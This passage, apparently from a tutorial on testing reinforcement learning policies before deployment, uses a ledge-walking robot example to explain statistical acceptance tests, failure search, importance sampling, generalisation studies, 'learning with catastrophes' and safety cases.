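The calculations also assume that the owner tests one policy once. If a developer submits 20 policies that all have a true failure rate of 2%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 149-trip test. Retraining and retesting until a policy passes has the same effect. To avoid this, the owner can choose one policy first and then test it on new trips, or require each of the 20 to complete 297 trips without a failure.

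### Tests under the nominal model

The policy that takes the ledge on a quarter of trips falls on 2% of trips under the nominal model and on 5.25% under the worst one. A million simulated trips under the nominal model would measure the 2% to within about 0.03 percentage points but give no information about the worst-case rate. To check that rate, the tester has to set the simulator so the robot falls on 15% of ledge trips and 2% of corridor trips. The policy would then have almost no chance of completing 149 trips without a fall.

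When nobody knows which model is the worst, the tester can try several. If the policy must pass in all of ten models, a 5% error rate for each test is strict enough, because a policy that is unsafe in any one of them has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. But requiring ten passes also rejects good policies more often. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every model would pass all ten 149-trip tests only 23% of the time. The tests also cover only the models the tester chose, so the results depend on the choice of uncertainty set.

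### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its trials on situations that the policy handles easily. An adversarial search instead looks for situations in which the policy fails. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* optimised maze layouts to find failures in agents that, on average, navigated mazes as well as humans. It found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

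The search is harder when the agent rarely fails, because there are few failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict from the starting situation whether the agent will fail. The network learned from failures by earlier, weaker versions of the agent, many of which had already been recorded during training. In simulated driving and humanoid control, searching with these predictions found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

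The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That is plausible for a robot that gradually gets better at balancing. But if the early versions all fell near the start of the ledge, the network would have no examples of failures at the far end, which only the final version reaches.

These searches are also useful outside research benchmarks. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both found rare failures where random simulation had found none. The researchers then looked for patterns in the failures, including in the sensor noise, to help engineers diagnose them.

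A search that finds no failures is limited evidence that the policy is safe. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only part of the space of failures. A search that does find a failure doesn't give a failure rate, because the situation it found might arise every day or once in a century.

### Estimating a rate from rare failures

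Importance sampling turns deliberately difficult tests into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over failed trials of p(x)/q(x)

Here N is the number of trials, p(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

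Suppose strong gusts occur on 0.2% of trips, and the robot falls on half of those trips and on no others, so its failure rate is 0.1%. The tester simulates gusts on half of 1,000 trips and sees about 250 falls. Each fall is weighted by the real gust rate divided by the simulated one, 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, so the estimate is 250 × 0.004/1,000 = 0.1%. Testing at the real gust rate would need about 333,000 trips for the same precision.

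These savings matter for policies that rarely fail. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that fails in about 0.036% of simulated episodes. Random testing would take about 2,800 episodes on average to produce one failure, and about 280,000 to produce the roughly 100 failures needed to estimate the rate to within 20%. At that rate, 50 episodes on a real robot would have a 98% chance of producing no failures.

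The estimate is correct on average only if the test includes every situation in which the policy can fail. Suppose rockfalls also knock the robot over on another 0.1% of trips, which raises its true failure rate to 0.2%. If the simulator has no rockfalls, the estimate stays at 0.1% however many trips the tester runs. If the simulator has them on one trip in 100,000, only about 1% of 1,000-trip tests contain a rockfall, which counts as 100 falls and raises that test's estimate to about 10%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates the rates of rare failures in language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

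One precaution is to draw some of the test situations from ordinary use. If these make up a tenth of the trials, no single failure can count as more than ten failures. But a rockfall would then occur on only one test trip in 10,000, so the tester could still miss it.

Uesato and colleagues also used their failure predictor for importance sampling, and report that this too was orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

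### Generated scenarios with statistical guarantees

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use generated scenarios to improve the policy as well as to test it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy with PPO, and train a generative network on the states the policy encounters.
2. Run the policy 1,000 times and mark each run as safe or unsafe.
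3. Fit a strict and a loose boundary around the safe states. The states between the two are tentatively unsafe.
4. Generate more states like these, train the policy from starting points that lead to them, and compute new bounds on the failure rate.

The table shows the bounds, computed with a permitted error of 0.1%.

| Task | After ordinary training | After more ordinary training | After training on generated scenarios |
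|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 11% to 41% | 20% to 45% | 9% to 18% |
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 21% to 48% | 21% to 43% | 10% to 15% |

Training on the generated scenarios lowered the upper bounds a lot, but 15% and 18% are still far too high for most uses. The guarantee assumes that every starting state is safe and that the sampled runs represent those in deployment, so it doesn't cover a change in the environment.

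The formula also seems to give bounds that are too low. For a boundary with two adjustable parameters and no violations in 1,000 runs, it gives an upper bound of 0.47%, while the theorem it is based on gives about 0.9%. An owner who relies on such a bound should compute it from the theorem.

### Environments the agent has not seen

An agent can behave perfectly in every training environment and still be dangerous in a new one. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grids, each with one goal and one lava cell, then tested them on new layouts from the same distribution. Even after training on 1,000 grids, a standard agent still sometimes walked into the lava on new ones, although it could have failed harmlessly by running out of time.

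Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks made this less common. So did adding a classifier that blocked actions it predicted would be catastrophic, though the classifier also stopped the agent from solving some grids.

Averaging did not help significantly in CoinRun, a more complex game in which the agent jumps over lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the mistake comes several steps before the harm. Disagreement among five agents did help predict a fall one step ahead, especially after training on only ten levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using this disagreement to call for human help, but an agent in mid-air can no longer avoid the lava, so a warning one step ahead would often come too late.

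A policy trained under constraints can still fail. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight constrained algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients. Each policy was trained on one patient and then tested on nine others with different metabolisms. The main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the safe range, with a target of more than 80%.

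| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the target on the training patient but missed it on the new patients, where they did 8 to 13 percentage points worse. The eighth stayed below 40% on both. Training on a single patient is an extreme case, and a wider range of patients would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, the gap was not evident from the results on the training patient.

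Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose and discourages actions likely to take it out of range. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. For patients without a pump, the shield added less than one point for two of the algorithms and made glucose levels more variable. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the predictions wrong.

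Other recent studies also found that safety deteriorates in new conditions and that some methods reduce this loss. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), the comparison methods were trained with three agents and became less safe when tested with more, while the paper's own method stayed safe. In *SAFTER*, Benedictus (2026) trained a four-legged robot with a filter that checks whether the robot could still recover after each action. Its success rate in unseen simulated environments was up to 42 percentage points higher than that of CBF-RL, but on two real-world maps it succeeded in only 73.3% and 76.7% of runs.

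Safety Gym rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, which discourages memorising, but it doesn't reserve any layouts for testing. An owner should hold some environments back from training, and these should include kinds of change that the developers did not randomise.

### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed combining the search for failures with training. In his framework, called "learning with catastrophes", a catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. An overseer can judge from the record of any episode, real or invented, whether it is catastrophic, but the agent has no time to consult the overseer during a real episode.

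Since the overseer can judge invented episodes, the agent can learn about catastrophes without causing any. Before each real episode, training repeats these steps:

1. Search all possible environments for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe.
2. If there is one, add the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again.
3. If there is none, let the agent act.

A competent learner eventually stops causing catastrophes in the search, but a full search is impractical. With only two possible observations at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences to check. Christiano therefore suggested replacing the full search with an adversary that learns to generate dangerous situations, and letting the agent act once the adversary has failed a set number of times. This is practical but loses the guarantee, because the real environment may contain a danger that the adversary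 never generated. Christiano did not expect adversarial training to be enough on its own.

The framework also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One objection is that there may be no such policy. If the overseer judges only by outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment will produce a catastrophe however the agent acts. For example, a boulder could hit the robot whichever route it takes. The search would then always find a catastrophe, and the robot would never be allowed to act.

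One solution is to limit the environments in the search, which brings back the problem of choosing an uncertainty set. The other is to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. Christiano's definition is close to this, because it says an episode should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. The boulder would then not count against the policy. But the owner would still lose the robot, so deciding whether to accept the policy also requires an estimate of how often unavoidable accidents happen.

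### A policy that failed verification

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of an acceptance decision. A simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its destination on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 trials. A separate team then ran its own tests, which the developers had not seen, including 250 trials that started close to the obstacle.

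| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random trials | 250 trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches destination: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones: at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collisions: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials and would have passed on those alone. It missed two of the requirements in the targeted trials near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommended revising the training and test plans.

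The random trials were not enough to justify accepting the policy. With a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 57.6%. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the figures are averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 16.

### Accepting or rejecting the robot

The robot's owner could use this procedure:

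1. Before testing, write down what counts as a failure, the limit, the confidence level and the conditions of use.
2. Freeze the policy together with its shield and sensors, since a change to any of them changes the failure rate.
3. Have a separate team test it on environments held back from training, under the nominal model and the worst plausible one.
4. Search for failures with a fixed budget. Estimate how often each one would occur in use, and reject the policy if any is unacceptable at that rate.
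5. Check a sample of the trials by hand for failures that the detector missed.
6. Run supervised trips in the real environment and compare them with the simulation.
7. If the policy fails, retrain it and use fresh trials for the next test.

Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence that falls stay below 2% under the worst model, and passes a policy with at most 12 falls in 1,000 simulated trips. A policy that always takes the corridor has a worst-case rate of exactly 2%, so it has a 4% chance of passing. Taking the detour on half of all trips lowers the worst-case rate to 1% and raises the chance of passing to 79%, but it lowers the average return from 7.92 to 6.46.

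Step 6 is necessary because a simulator can be wrong in ways the uncertainty set doesn't cover. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that collision rates in simulation are no substitute for validation in the real system. However, testing on real trips can cause falls, about ten in a thousand trips if the true rate is 1%.

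The results then go into a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe this as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, made up of claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that also ties the case to a particular application and operating environment, so a case for the robot on this ledge would not cover another ledge.

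| Claim | Evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of failures is complete | Hazard analysis and accident records | A kind of harm that nobody listed |
| Falls stay below 2% under the worst model | Test results, with the number of trials | Related trials, repeated attempts or too small an uncertainty set |
| No common failure remains undiscovered | The search method, its budget and the situations it covered | Dangers that the search could not generate |
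| The simulator matches the real routes | Supervised real trips | New weather, tyres or cargo |
| The robot can stop safely when something goes wrong | Tests of the shield and the stopping procedure | A sensor that misses the danger |

The safety case needs updating after acceptance. Bragg and Habli (2018) point out in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that confidence in a safety case falls when its predictions no longer hold. They recommend watching for warning signs instead of waiting for accidents, which for the robot could mean counting how often it comes within 20 cm of the edge. If the robot keeps learning in use, the owner would also need evidence that each change to its policy is safe, because the original tests apply only to the policy the team froze.
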